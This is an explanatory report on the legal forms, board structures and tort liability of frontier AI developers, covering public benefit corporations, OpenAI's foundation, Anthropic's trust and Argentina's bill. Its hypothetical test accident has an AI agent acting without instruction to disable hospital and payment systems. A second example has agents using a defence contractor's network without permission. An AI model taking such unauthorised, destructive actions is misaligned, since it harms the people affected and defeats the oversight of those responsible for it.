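# Legal forms and new legal categories for frontier AI developers

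## What a legal status decides

Frontier AI developers are organisations that build AI systems at or near the highest level of capability. The best known, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are all businesses. OpenAI and Anthropic each operate through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, an ordinary listed corporation. Other possible arrangements include compulsory licences, state ownership, and an international organisation that builds the most capable systems itself. Any of these would change a developer's legal status, meaning the set of rules that apply to an organisation because of how the law classifies it. Those rules matter most when something goes wrong, because they determine who had the power to prevent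 the harm, whose money goes to the victims and which courts can hear the case.

### Legal persons

A legal person is anything the law lets own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. Human beings are legal persons because they are human. Almost all legal systems also recognise what *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) calls juridical persons. Corporations are the usual example, but religious, governmental and intergovernmental bodies can also qualify. India has given this status to temples, New Zealand to a river and Ecuador to its ecosystem. A state can evidently make almost anything a legal person, and the harder decisions are about which rules come with the status.

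Legal theorists disagree about what a corporation is. One school treats it as shorthand for a set of private agreements among the people involved. Another treats it as a creation of the state, as the US Supreme Court did in 1819 when it described a corporation as "an artificial being, invisible, intangible". A third holds that organisations develop interests of their own, which the law merely acknowledges. The disagreement matters somewhat for AI developers, because a state that grants legal personality can more easily justify attaching conditions to it, but it probably should not carry much weight. Chesterman observes that in practice the state decides whether to recognise a legal person, and cites the philosopher John Dewey's 1926 remark that courts and legislators manage without an agreed theory. Examining the particular rules one at a time is more useful.

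Legal personhood lets a company own assets separately from its shareholders. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, says in the Presidencia de la Nación's *Legal personhood for AI companies* (2026) that legal personhood serves to give an organisation a net worth and to centralise the legal relationships that arise from its activities. An AI company owns its computers, its contracts and its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), while its shareholders own only shares. The company's creditors can therefore take the computers if it owes them money, but a shareholder's creditors can take that person's shares and not the computers. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins traces this rule in English law to *Salomon v Salomon*, an 1897 case about a boot manufacturer who had sold his business to a company in which he held all but six of the 20,007 shares. When the company failed, the House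 of Lords refused to make him pay its debts.

That outcome also depended on limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose what they invested but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose an investor pays $1 million for shares and the company collapses owing $10 million more than it has. The investor loses the $1 million, and the creditors go without the $10 million. The company itself still owes all its debts. Not every legal person gives its owners this protection. In most US states a general partnership is a legal person, yet each partner owes all its debts. Courts can also set limited liability aside, or "pierce the corporate veil", where people use a company to commit fraud or injustice, as Chesterman notes.

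A company acts through people, so the law needs a rule for attributing their conduct to it. An employer must generally pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it did nothing wrong itself, and the employee remains liable too. In *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein write that if a Walmart worker goes rogue, the law holds the worker liable, but not necessarily the shareholders. Walmart, which has its own assets, stands between the two. Trowers & Hamlins note that directors can be personally liable for wrongful trading (carrying on business when insolvency is unavoidable) and that executives can face prosecution and disqualification.

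The place whose law creates an organisation is its home jurisdiction, and that law also governs its internal affairs. US company law is mostly state law, so a developer can be a Delaware corporation with its offices and staff in California. Delaware law determines what the directors owe the shareholders, while California can regulate what the company does in California. To other countries, the developer's home is the United States.

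States and international organisations have immunity, which stops courts from hearing cases against them unless an exception or a waiver applies. A private company ordinarily has none, but a developer that became part of a government or an international organisation might acquire it.

### Form, category and special status

Proposals for a "new legal category" for AI developers tend to conflate legal form, regulatory category and special status. Legal form is the kind of legal person an organisation is, such as a corporation, a nonprofit, a state agency or an international organisation. A regulatory category is a class defined in a statute whose members take on extra duties without changing their legal form. Special status is a licence, certificate, charter or designation that a government gives to particular organisations. A frontier AI developer could have all three, as an airline does.

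| Layer | How an organisation comes to have it | US airline | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Founders choose from the forms on offer, or a government or treaty creates the body | Delaware corporation | Delaware public benefit corporation |
| Regulatory category | It meets the definition in a statute | "Air carrier" in federal aviation law | "Large frontier developer" in California's 2025 frontier AI law |
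| Special status | An authority grants or imposes it | Operating certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration | A licence, if a country required one |

Deciding whether developers need a new category or can keep an existing form therefore involves several choices. A legislature could leave every developer a corporation and add duties by statute. It could also require a licence, or it could create a new kind of company and impose no extra duties. These choices affect one another. To get permission to fly, a US airline must be a "citizen of the United States", which for a corporation means, among other things, having an American president, a board that is at least two-thirds American and at least 75 percent of its voting shares owned by Americans. A licence for AI developers could likewise restrict who owns and runs them.

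A recent bill in Argentina shows how legal forms and regulatory categories can be confused. The government sent it to Congress on 29 May 2026 to rewrite the country's companies law, and The Next Web's *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans* (2026) describes it as creating a new category, the "non-human corporation". One part of the bill, Article 14, adds a regulatory category on top of existing legal forms. As quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, it applies to a company of any type in the law that pursues its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees for its ordinary operation. According to the law firm Marval's summary, *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* (2026), such a company would answer with its own assets for damage its AI agents cause and would have to include the word "Automated" in its name.

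The bill would also create a new legal form, the decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO), which operates by rules written into software on a shared digital ledger. The Next Web reports that a DAO would still need a human legal representative and a human promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation.

The automated company may end up with a responsible person too. In August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the ruling bloc in the Senate, announced a change to the bill after objections that nobody identifiable would answer for such companies. iProfesional's *El Gobierno dio marcha atrás con las sociedades automatizadas sin participación humana* (2026) reports that a natural or legal person would have to take responsibility, though the final wording was still to come. If a legal person is enough, the responsible party could be another company. The bill had not become law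 when iProfesional published *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados que podrán operar con inteligencia artificial*, and Perfil's *Qué dicen la Ley de cabotaje y el Super RIGI* (2026) does not list it among the bills for Congress's extraordinary session in December 2026.

The argument over the bill was partly about special status. The historian Yuval Noah Harari warned that companies without accountable humans could act as the Dutch East India Company did when it burned down the port of Jayakarta in 1619 and went on to rule the region. Milei replied that the abuse came from the sovereign powers the Dutch state had delegated to that company, including military force and the right to make treaties. He blames the charter rather than the corporate form. That seems right but incomplete, because the corporate form allowed the company to pool so much private money to use those powers.

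The legal status of the organisation that trains a model and sells access to it is a separate question from whether the model, or some vehicle for it, should hold rights and duties. Argentina's bill would not make a program a legal person, as iProfesional points out, because the company would hold the rights, obligations and assets. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib propose a similar entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could hold property, make contracts and litigate in its own name. Each of its acts would have to bear a secure digital certificate, so that a victim could trace the act to a registered company and its human owners. The proposal mainly aims to identify which AI caused a harm and to put some assets at legal risk, and the same scholars criticise Argentina's bill for omitting the registry, the digital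 keys and the disclosure of owners. Chesterman opposes personhood for AI systems themselves, partly because a manufacturer could then argue that the machine should pay, which would leave the victim uncompensated if the machine owns nothing. Neither the bill nor the A-corp would change what kind of organisation OpenAI or Anthropic is. At most, a developer might come to own automated companies, as any other shareholder could.

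### Three kinds of jurisdiction

"Jurisdiction" can mean a place with its own legal system, as in "home jurisdiction", but lawyers also use it for three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules that apply to a person or an event. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to hear and decide a case. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make people comply, by seizing property, closing a business or arresting someone.

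A government can have one of these powers without the others. Suppose an American developer's model damages a hospital in Germany. Germany can make rules about harm done on its territory, and a German court may well be able to hear the hospital's claim. German officials can seize what the developer has in Germany, such as an office, a bank account or payments due from German customers, but they cannot seize a data centre in Texas. To collect from assets in the United States, the hospital must persuade an American court to enforce the German judgment. Enforcement depends much more strictly on territory than the other two powers do, so the location of a developer's assets can matter as much as the content of the law.

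### The test accident

Legal statuses are easier to compare against a fixed set of facts, so this section applies them to an invented accident. Nothing like it has happened, and its figures are round numbers chosen for comparison, not forecasts.

A frontier AI developer based in the United States sells access to an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks on customers' computer systems instead of only answering questions. The model disables payment and hospital systems, causing losses of $120 billion in the United States and $80 billion abroad. After the accident, everything that creditors could take or sell is worth $40 billion, and insurance adds $2 billion.

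The $200 billion is what people and organisations lost. Courts might award less, because the law does not compensate every kind of loss. The $40 billion is the value of the developer's assets after the accident, when creditors collect. Investors might have valued the developer far higher a week earlier, but that price would have depended on expected sales, and many customers would leave after the accident. Together the assets and the insurance cover 21 percent of the losses.

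The accident has two versions. In version A, a customer misused the model, so there is a human wrongdoer, and much of the case against the developer depends on whether it should have foreseen and blocked the misuse. In version B, the model acted without instruction. The rule about employees does not straightforwardly apply, because the model is not an employee, and Chesterman notes that both negligence and liability for others' acts presume a chain of human causation. Victims would have to show a human failing in how the developer trained, tested or released the model, or rely on a rule that imposes liability without fault.

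In both versions of the test accident, everyone knows whose model it was, which puts the victims in a better position than they might be in practice. Arbel and colleagues imagine a group of AI agents from several developers that improves a household's internet connection by using a defence contractor's network. Months later, nobody can establish which AI made the decision.

Three questions apply to every legal status: who could have stopped the accident, who pays for it, and which courts and governments have authority.

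The people who could have stopped it had the legal power to block a decision and enough information to use that power in time. Depending on the legal status, they might be directors, a controlling shareholder, a licensing official, the member states of an international organisation, or a government with a golden share (a share whose holder can veto named decisions). In version A, someone could also have cut off the customer. In version B, the decisions that mattered probably came earlier, when the developer chose to release the model and to let it act with little supervision. In either version, people with the power to intervene might not have used it.

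The developer's assets and its insurer can cover at most $42 billion of the $200 billion. The victims bear the remaining $158 billion unless some rule moves it to shareholders, to the customer in version A, to other companies in the industry or to taxpayers. Limited liability ordinarily protects the shareholders, and few customers could pay that much.

The authority to make rules, the authority to judge and the authority to enforce each have to be checked, once for the $120 billion at home and again for the $80 billion abroad. An American hospital can sue in the country where the developer and probably most of its property are, unless the developer's status gives it immunity. A foreign hospital may find that its own country's law supports its claim and its own courts will hear the case, but that those courts can seize little of the developer's property.

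## Public benefit corporations, trusts and founder shares

In a company, the people who can stop a dangerous decision are the executives, the directors who appoint them, and whoever has the votes to replace the directors. This is true of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, which all operate through corporations. They differ in whose interests the directors must consider and in who chooses the directors, and the second difference has probably mattered more.

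### The duties of an ordinary board

Shareholders of a Delaware corporation elect its directors, who run the company or supervise the people who do. The directors appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. They owe the company and its shareholders a duty of care, to inform themselves adequately before deciding, and a duty of loyalty, to act in good faith for the company's benefit instead of their own. Courts rarely overturn their decisions, because under the business judgment rule a judge presumes that informed directors with no personal stake in a decision acted properly, and lets the decision stand unless it was irrational.

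An ordinary board therefore has wide freedom to be cautious. Directors who hold back a model because they fear lawsuits, bad publicity or new regulation can say they are protecting shareholders' long-run returns, and a Delaware court would almost certainly accept that. They run into trouble if they admit they are not acting for the shareholders at all. In *eBay v. Newmark*, a 2010 case about the classified-advertising site Craigslist, a Delaware judge struck down a takeover defence that the controlling shareholders had justified by the site's community-minded culture. The judge held that because they had chosen a for-profit company, they could not openly run it with the aim of not maximising its value for stockholders. Directors also lose much of their freedom when they sell control of the company. Since the *Revlon* case of 1986, they have had to seek the best price reasonably available,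 even if the highest bidder would be the most reckless owner of the technology.

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how venture capital firms that back a startup usually take board seats and preferred shares. Through the board, they can hire and fire senior managers, approve budgets and influence a decision to sell the company. The paper examines OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI because all three departed from this pattern, at least for a while.

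### Delaware's public benefit statute

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is an ordinary Delaware corporation with a few rules changed. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the company must name one or more specific public benefits in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document often called its charter. Anthropic's stated benefit is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". A PBC's board must balance its stated benefit with the interests of shareholders and of people the company affects.

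The statute assigns no weights to these interests and protects directors who balance them in almost any way. A director meets the duty if the decision is informed and disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", a standard very close to the business judgment rule. Directors owe no duty to the people affected by the company's conduct on account of their interest, so a hospital that lost its computer systems in the test accident could not sue the directors for balancing badly. Directors will also seldom pay out of their own pockets. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by a director without a conflict of interest does not by itself count as disloyalty or bad faith under the rules on shielding directors from damages and paying their legal costs.

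At least every two years, the company must send shareholders a statement on how well it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The board sets the objectives, chooses the standards for measuring progress, and assesses whether the company has met them. The company doesn't have to publish the statement or have an outsider check it, although its charter or bylaws can require both.

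Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the outstanding shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. If the company's shares trade on a national exchange, the threshold is the lesser of 2 percent and shares worth $2 million. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of more than $1 trillion, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic’s massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*, so the listing lowered the stake needed to sue from more than $20 billion to $2 million. OpenAI has delayed its own listing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and the 2 percent rule still applies to it. If OpenAI were worth $500 billion, plaintiffs would together need $10 billion of its shares.

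Anyone who meets the threshold can sue over too little profit or too little care for the public benefit. Either kind of suit would be hard to win, since the plaintiff would have to show that the directors were conflicted or uninformed, or that no sensible person would have approved the decision. A company can also stop being a PBC. The subchapter requires no special vote for this, so an ordinary charter amendment should be enough unless the charter itself makes it harder.

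### OpenAI: a foundation above the company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders and must use its assets for its charitable purpose. It could not raise enough money that way, so in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary. Investors' returns were capped, at 100 times their money for the earliest ones, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary and had no duty to increase profits for investors. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that this allowed the board to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive, in November 2023.

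In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation (PBC) and removed the cap on investors' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) puts its stake at 26 percent. The other shareholders could normally outvote a 26 percent holder in board elections, but the foundation has the separate power to appoint and remove every director of the PBC.

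State attorneys general supervise charities and can go to court to prevent the misuse of charitable assets. OpenAI's nonprofit was a Delaware corporation based in California, so the restructuring could not safely proceed if either state's attorney general objected. Both agreed not to object, subject to conditions. A memorandum with California's attorney general records the foundation's power over the PBC's directors. It also gives the foundation's Safety and Security Committee the authority to require changes to safety procedures, and even to halt the release of a model that already meets the company's own safety thresholds. Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, obtained a commitment that the PBC's directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

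Jennings's condition removes balancing on safety, where it would be most dangerous, and the agreements give public officials an interest in enforcing that condition. The PBC statute by itself does neither. Legally, OpenAI's safety committee is probably the strongest internal check at any of the four developers.

It is harder to know how strong this oversight is in practice. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, an internal advisory group assesses a model and recommends safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates makes the final decision unless the safety committee steps in to overrule it. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the PBC's board, so they would often be supervising themselves. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that with such overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits", and that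 companies need to disclose so little that outsiders can barely judge how well they are governed. OpenAI has partly addressed the overlap. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined that board in September 2026, attends the PBC's board as a non-voting observer.

The agreements might not last, either. One expert told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the October 2025 terms.

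### Anthropic: a trust and a founders' share

Anthropic started from the PBC form and added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which holds a special class of share whose only real function is to elect directors. The trust is meant to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it intended the trust to give directors the right incentives at "key junctures" where their decisions would reach far beyond the company. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) presents the trust as the main innovation, since the PBC form only allows a board to weigh the public interest.

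The trust's power grew slowly. By late 2023 it had chosen one of five directors, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston quotes Anthropic's statement of April 2026 that trust-appointed directors had become a majority, after the trust chose Vas Narasimhan, a physician and the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. In its announcement, Anthropic emphasised that he had overseen more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry.

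Anthropic then prepared to sell shares to the public, and its 2026 prospectus set out five classes of stock. The table combines the descriptions in International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* and NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share | Yes |
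| F | A company whose members are the seven founders | 50.1 percent of the total on most matters | No |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board | No |
| E | Employees other than founders | A few special matters | No |
| N | Business partners | None unless the law requires one | Yes |

The founders decide by majority how to use the single Class F share, with one vote each, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four founders can therefore direct 50.1 percent of the shareholder vote. Class A shareholders have the other 49.9 percent. They include the founders, and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists more than 240 million Class A shares for each of them. The trust elects four of the seven directors and the founders effectively elect the other three, so public investors cannot elect any director against the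 founders' wishes.

If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, this arrangement ends after a 450-day transition. Anthropic then cancels the founders' share and the employees' Class E shares without payment, which would leave the trust as the only holder with special control.

### Who would win a dispute over a release

Suppose Anthropic has finished a model. Some people inside the company want two more months of tests, and others want to release it now.

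The decision begins with management. Under version 3.0 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, the chief executive and a designated officer give final approval, and the board and the trust receive the reports, according to Conservative Free Press' *Trillion-Dollar Gamble on AI Doom*. Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit requirement in the prospectus to defer to the board on such questions. The directors do not strictly need one, because Delaware law gives the board authority over the company's affairs. A majority of directors could order the chief executive to wait and dismiss one who refused.

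If the founders want to release a model and the trustees want to wait, the trustees cannot order a delay or fire the chief executive. They can only elect and remove four of the seven directors and hope that those four agree with them. If the three founder-elected directors vote for release, all four of the others must vote against it to block it.

The trustees could normally replace a defector, but one of their four seats is less secure than the others. Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, points out in The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) that a committee controlled by the founders can help overrule the trust's choice for that seat. This may be the nominating and governance committee, the only one for which Anthropic claims an exemption from the stock exchange's independence rules. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*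 (2026) names Daniela Amodei, a founder and the company's president, as a member of that committee. In a long dispute, the trust and the founders could each count on three seats, and the director in the seventh would decide.

More drastically, the founders can dissolve the trust. NPR reports that this takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of the shareholders with voting rights. It is unclear how much the shareholder vote adds, since the founders could win it alone if their special share counted at its usual 50.1 percent. The experts who have studied the terms seem to think that the founders need allies. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the founders and employees could side against the trustees in a fight over safety and "neutralize their control rights". In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, also concludes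 that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees hold the Class E shares, which vote on special matters. Mowshowitz adds that an employee's allotment depends almost entirely on how much stock they have pledged to charity.

The answer therefore depends on time and on whether the founders agree with one another. Four directors acting together can stop a release immediately, and their decision would ordinarily stand for the weeks a shareholder vote takes. If the founders are unanimous and have enough support, they could then abolish the body that elected those directors. The directors would know this beforehand, so they might give way long before a vote. If even one founder sided with the trustees, the trust would survive and the dispute would come down to the contested seat.

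The founders might instead want to delay a model's release while the trust's directors want to go ahead. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body and not like an AI safety body, and Narasimhan's appointment fits that reading. Founders who run the company could just not release the model. The board could dismiss them for it, but would be removing the people whom many employees and customers follow.

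Investors have the least formal power. Before the listing, a supermajority of them could terminate the trust arrangement, as Fortune reported in June 2026. Public shareholders can now sell their shares, complain, or bring the lawsuit that the PBC statute allows. Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, told HeadTopics that the founders' control leaves no way to seek accountability through shareholder activism. This is a drawback, but in most disputes over a release it probably favours caution, because investors are more likely to press for earlier releases than for later ones.

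The trust's independence is also uncertain. The founders helped select the initial trustees, who might therefore never start the fight described above. Frazier called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts" on their character.

### xAI and Google DeepMind

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a similar form in 2023 and then gave it up. It registered as a benefit corporation in Nevada, whose law provides for its own version of the PBC, with the advancement of a collective understanding of the universe as its purpose. By May 2024 it had ended that status. Musk was at that time suing OpenAI for abandoning its charitable mission. No trust or foundation stood above xAI, and no attorney general had attached conditions to its status, so nobody outside the company had to agree. The company has since become part of SpaceX, whose stock market listing in 2026 concentrated power with Musk, as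 The Straits Times notes.

Google DeepMind has never had a special legal form that would bind its parent. Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014 and merged it with its own AI research group in 2023. DeepMind's founders negotiated for years for more legal independence but failed to get it. Its managers answer to the chief executive of Alphabet, Google's parent, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, together hold a majority of Alphabet's votes through a class of shares with ten votes each. Anthropic is therefore not the only developer with founder control, but at Alphabet no other body chooses any directors, and the board owes the ordinary duties to shareholders.

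### What happened when the structures came under pressure

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known case. The nonprofit board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. By 20 November nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Fan and Nguyen record that Microsoft had assured the staff of jobs there. On 22 November Altman returned as chief executive, and OpenAI formed a new board with only one of the previous directors.

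The board had the legal power to do what it did, and no court reversed its decision. It lost because it could not stop the staff from leaving, and a developer is worth little without its researchers. The employees also had reason to want the company to succeed commercially, since they held valuable shares.

The case is weaker evidence about safety than people sometimes suppose. Fan and Nguyen mention one source who attributed the conflict to a split between commercial ambitions and the nonprofit mission. An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal, according to Stokel-Walker. A board that stopped the release of a specific model and explained the danger might keep more of its staff, or might lose them just as fast.

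Brian Israel, then Anthropic's general counsel, told worried investors and customers that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. A spokesperson told TheWrap that the trust could not remove the chief executive, even once it had chosen a majority of the board. The trust still formally lacks that power, but the directors have it, and the trust now elects most of them. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who had spoken with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a similar crisis was possible.

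In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the commitments in its Responsible Scaling Policy to hold back, whatever competitors did, models whose dangers exceeded its safeguards. Neither the company's PBC status nor its trust prevented the change, although the company had presented both as protection for its mission. The commitments were in a policy that the company could rewrite, and the charter contained only the general purpose.

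It is difficult to say whether Anthropic sacrificed its mission or revised its view of how to pursue it. A company might conclude that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals because it honestly believes so, or because pausing is expensive. The PBC statute does not help distinguish these motives, because it would protect informed and disinterested directors who made the decision for either reason. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will slow down only if the industry does, and that it expects to lose to competitors if it fails to use AI to improve AI. NPR reported that Anthropic's position on the day of its listing was that it would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe.

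Maroussia Lévesque, a law professor at Queen's University in Canada, compares the developers more systematically in *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026). The report covers three companies with similar missions and different structures: Alphabet as a traditional corporation, OpenAI through its successive forms, and Anthropic with its PBC and trust. It describes each structure, examines what the companies did, and considers ways to enforce their missions. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. The report attributes this to the cost of the work, because companies that must keep raising money to train and run AI systems cannot easily make decisions that investors dislike. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

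The comparison is useful because it covers conduct as well as legal documents, but it cannot establish much about cause. Three companies are a small sample, and they compete for the same researchers, customers and investors. If they behave alike, the structures may have no effect, or competition may hide an effect that would appear in a calmer industry. Founders also choose their company's structure, so a cautious company might have been cautious under any structure. Decisions that a board quietly blocked will rarely appear in public records, which biases such studies towards finding that boards have no effect.

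The phrase "any tension" also seems too strong. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model after internal tests showed that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use, and kept the original for selected partners. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped them to delay, and that this happened "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". The delay shows that the company could give up some revenue for safety when it had a lead, but not that the trust would have prevailed against founders who disagreed.

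### The case for the PBC form

Defenders of the PBC make a more modest claim than the one Lévesque rejects. Michael Dorff, who runs a business law institute at UCLA, told HeadTopics that the form lets companies that are sincere about their missions pursue them "without fear of being sued". On this view, the statute protects directors who refuse a profitable act but does not force them to refuse. They can say openly that they are forgoing a profitable release because of the danger to others, a kind of reason the directors in the Craigslist case could not safely give. They can also reject a high takeover bid if the buyer would abandon the safety work, or sell to a lower bidder who would continue it.

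Both claims can be true, because Dorff describes what the law permits and Lévesque describes what the companies did under it. The public benefit corporation form helps directors who already want to be careful, but it does nothing to make other directors careful. This is presumably why Anthropic added a trust and why the attorneys general wanted a foundation to control OpenAI's board.

The permission adds more when the danger is larger. For a small risk, an ordinary board can almost always justify delay as good for shareholders in the long run. But in a case like the test accident, total losses are several times what the company is worth. Directors who think only of shareholders would count what shareholders might lose. PBC directors may also count the losses of the hospitals and everyone else, so they might properly refuse a gamble that was attractive to shareholders.

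Jill Fisch, a business law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told HeadTopics that what counts as socially responsible AI "is just really contestable". Better drafting would only partly solve this problem. A board could sincerely believe that the long-term benefit of humanity requires it to release a risky model before a competitor does. Even a board with no interest in profit would have to decide whether such a release was responsible, and the PBC form gives it no method for doing so.

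### A compulsory safety committee

Fan and Nguyen propose amending corporate law to require AI startups to have a board-level committee on AI safety. They object that each company has invented its own structure, and that these structures brought conflicts between mission and profit into the boardroom. A common legal requirement would make a board committee responsible for safety in every company, and a later board could not abolish the committee.

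The audit committee is a precedent for a safety committee. After the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, the United States required listed companies to give independent directors responsibility for the outside auditors. That worked partly because auditors have accounting standards to apply and regulators who inspect them. A safety committee would have fewer established standards and less regulatory inspection to rely on.

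OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release, and KSL lists the members of a safety and risk committee on Anthropic's board. A law that only required a safety committee to exist would therefore change little at either company. Requiring a committee with independent members, its own staff and the right to block a release would be a substantial change, particularly at xAI, where no trust or foundation can overrule the controlling shareholder. A rule limited to startups would miss Google DeepMind, and there seems to be little reason to exempt a developer because its parent is large and old. If only one state adopted the rule, companies could reincorporate elsewhere.

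### Who could have stopped the test accident

Applying each structure to the company in the test accident gives the following answers for the decision to release the model.

| Structure | Who approves the release | Who could overrule them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a designee | Foundation's safety committee; PBC board; foundation, by replacing directors | Overlapping boards; staff could leave |
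| Anthropic | Chief executive and the officer responsible for the scaling policy | Any four of the seven directors | United founders with enough allies could dissolve the trust |
| xAI within SpaceX | Executives who answer to Musk | In practice, Musk | Nobody independent of Musk |
| Google DeepMind | Managers of Google DeepMind and Google | Alphabet's chief executive and board; Page and Brin, by replacing directors | Directors answer only to shareholders |

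Every structure gives someone the legal power to block a release. OpenAI's and Anthropic's have an advantage over the other two because they give it to people who do not depend on the chief executive for their positions. Those people would still need to know that the model was dangerous. In version B, where the model acts without instruction, the warning signs would probably appear in test results that employees saw months before the release decision. A director would learn of them only if management passed them on or the director knew what to ask for. OpenAI's safety committee could in principle intervene before that decision, since it can demand changes to safety procedures.

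In version A, where a customer misuses the model, the directors matter less. They could have insisted on better customer screening or refused to sell access to such a capable agent. Once the misuse began, the only people in the company who could act in time would be the employees watching the system, and they would need permission to cut off a paying customer without waiting for a board meeting.

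## Who pays when a company causes harm

If a released model causes harm, the victims have to claim against the company, mostly under tort law, the part of civil law that makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause to others. In the United States this is mainly state law that judges have developed case by case, with few special rules for AI. A claim against OpenAI is therefore handled much like a claim against a carmaker. A victim who wins still has to collect the money.

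### Proving that the developer was careless

Negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing American law, according to Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A claimant must show that the developer owed them a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused an injury of a kind the law compensates.

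Liability for the test accident would depend heavily on the kind of injury. Negligence law covers bodily injury and damaged property, but imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances. A patient harmed by a hospital's system failure has a conventional claim, but a shop that lost a week of sales because card payments stopped may have none, however careless the developer was. Much of the $200 billion would probably be losses like the shop's. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend the duty to cases in which a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, and sabotaging a payment system would seem to qualify.

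Showing a breach is harder in version B, where the model acted without instruction. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that victims will struggle because they must identify a reasonable step that would have prevented the injury. Under current law, he says, not releasing the system does not count as such a step. Ramakrishnan disagrees. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason to treat the release of a model differently. He found no case in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict. Developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. In one such case, the family of a teenager named Adam Raine alleges that a model encouraged his suicide and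 that OpenAI had squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week before releasing it. OpenAI answers that it tested the model thoroughly.

Ramakrishnan's reading seems more plausible for an accident as gross as version B. He would also let a clear malfunction count as enough evidence of carelessness to put a case before a jury, which would spare victims some of the cost of searching a developer's files. In California, a 2025 statute already bars defendants from escaping civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, although the victim must still prove everything else.

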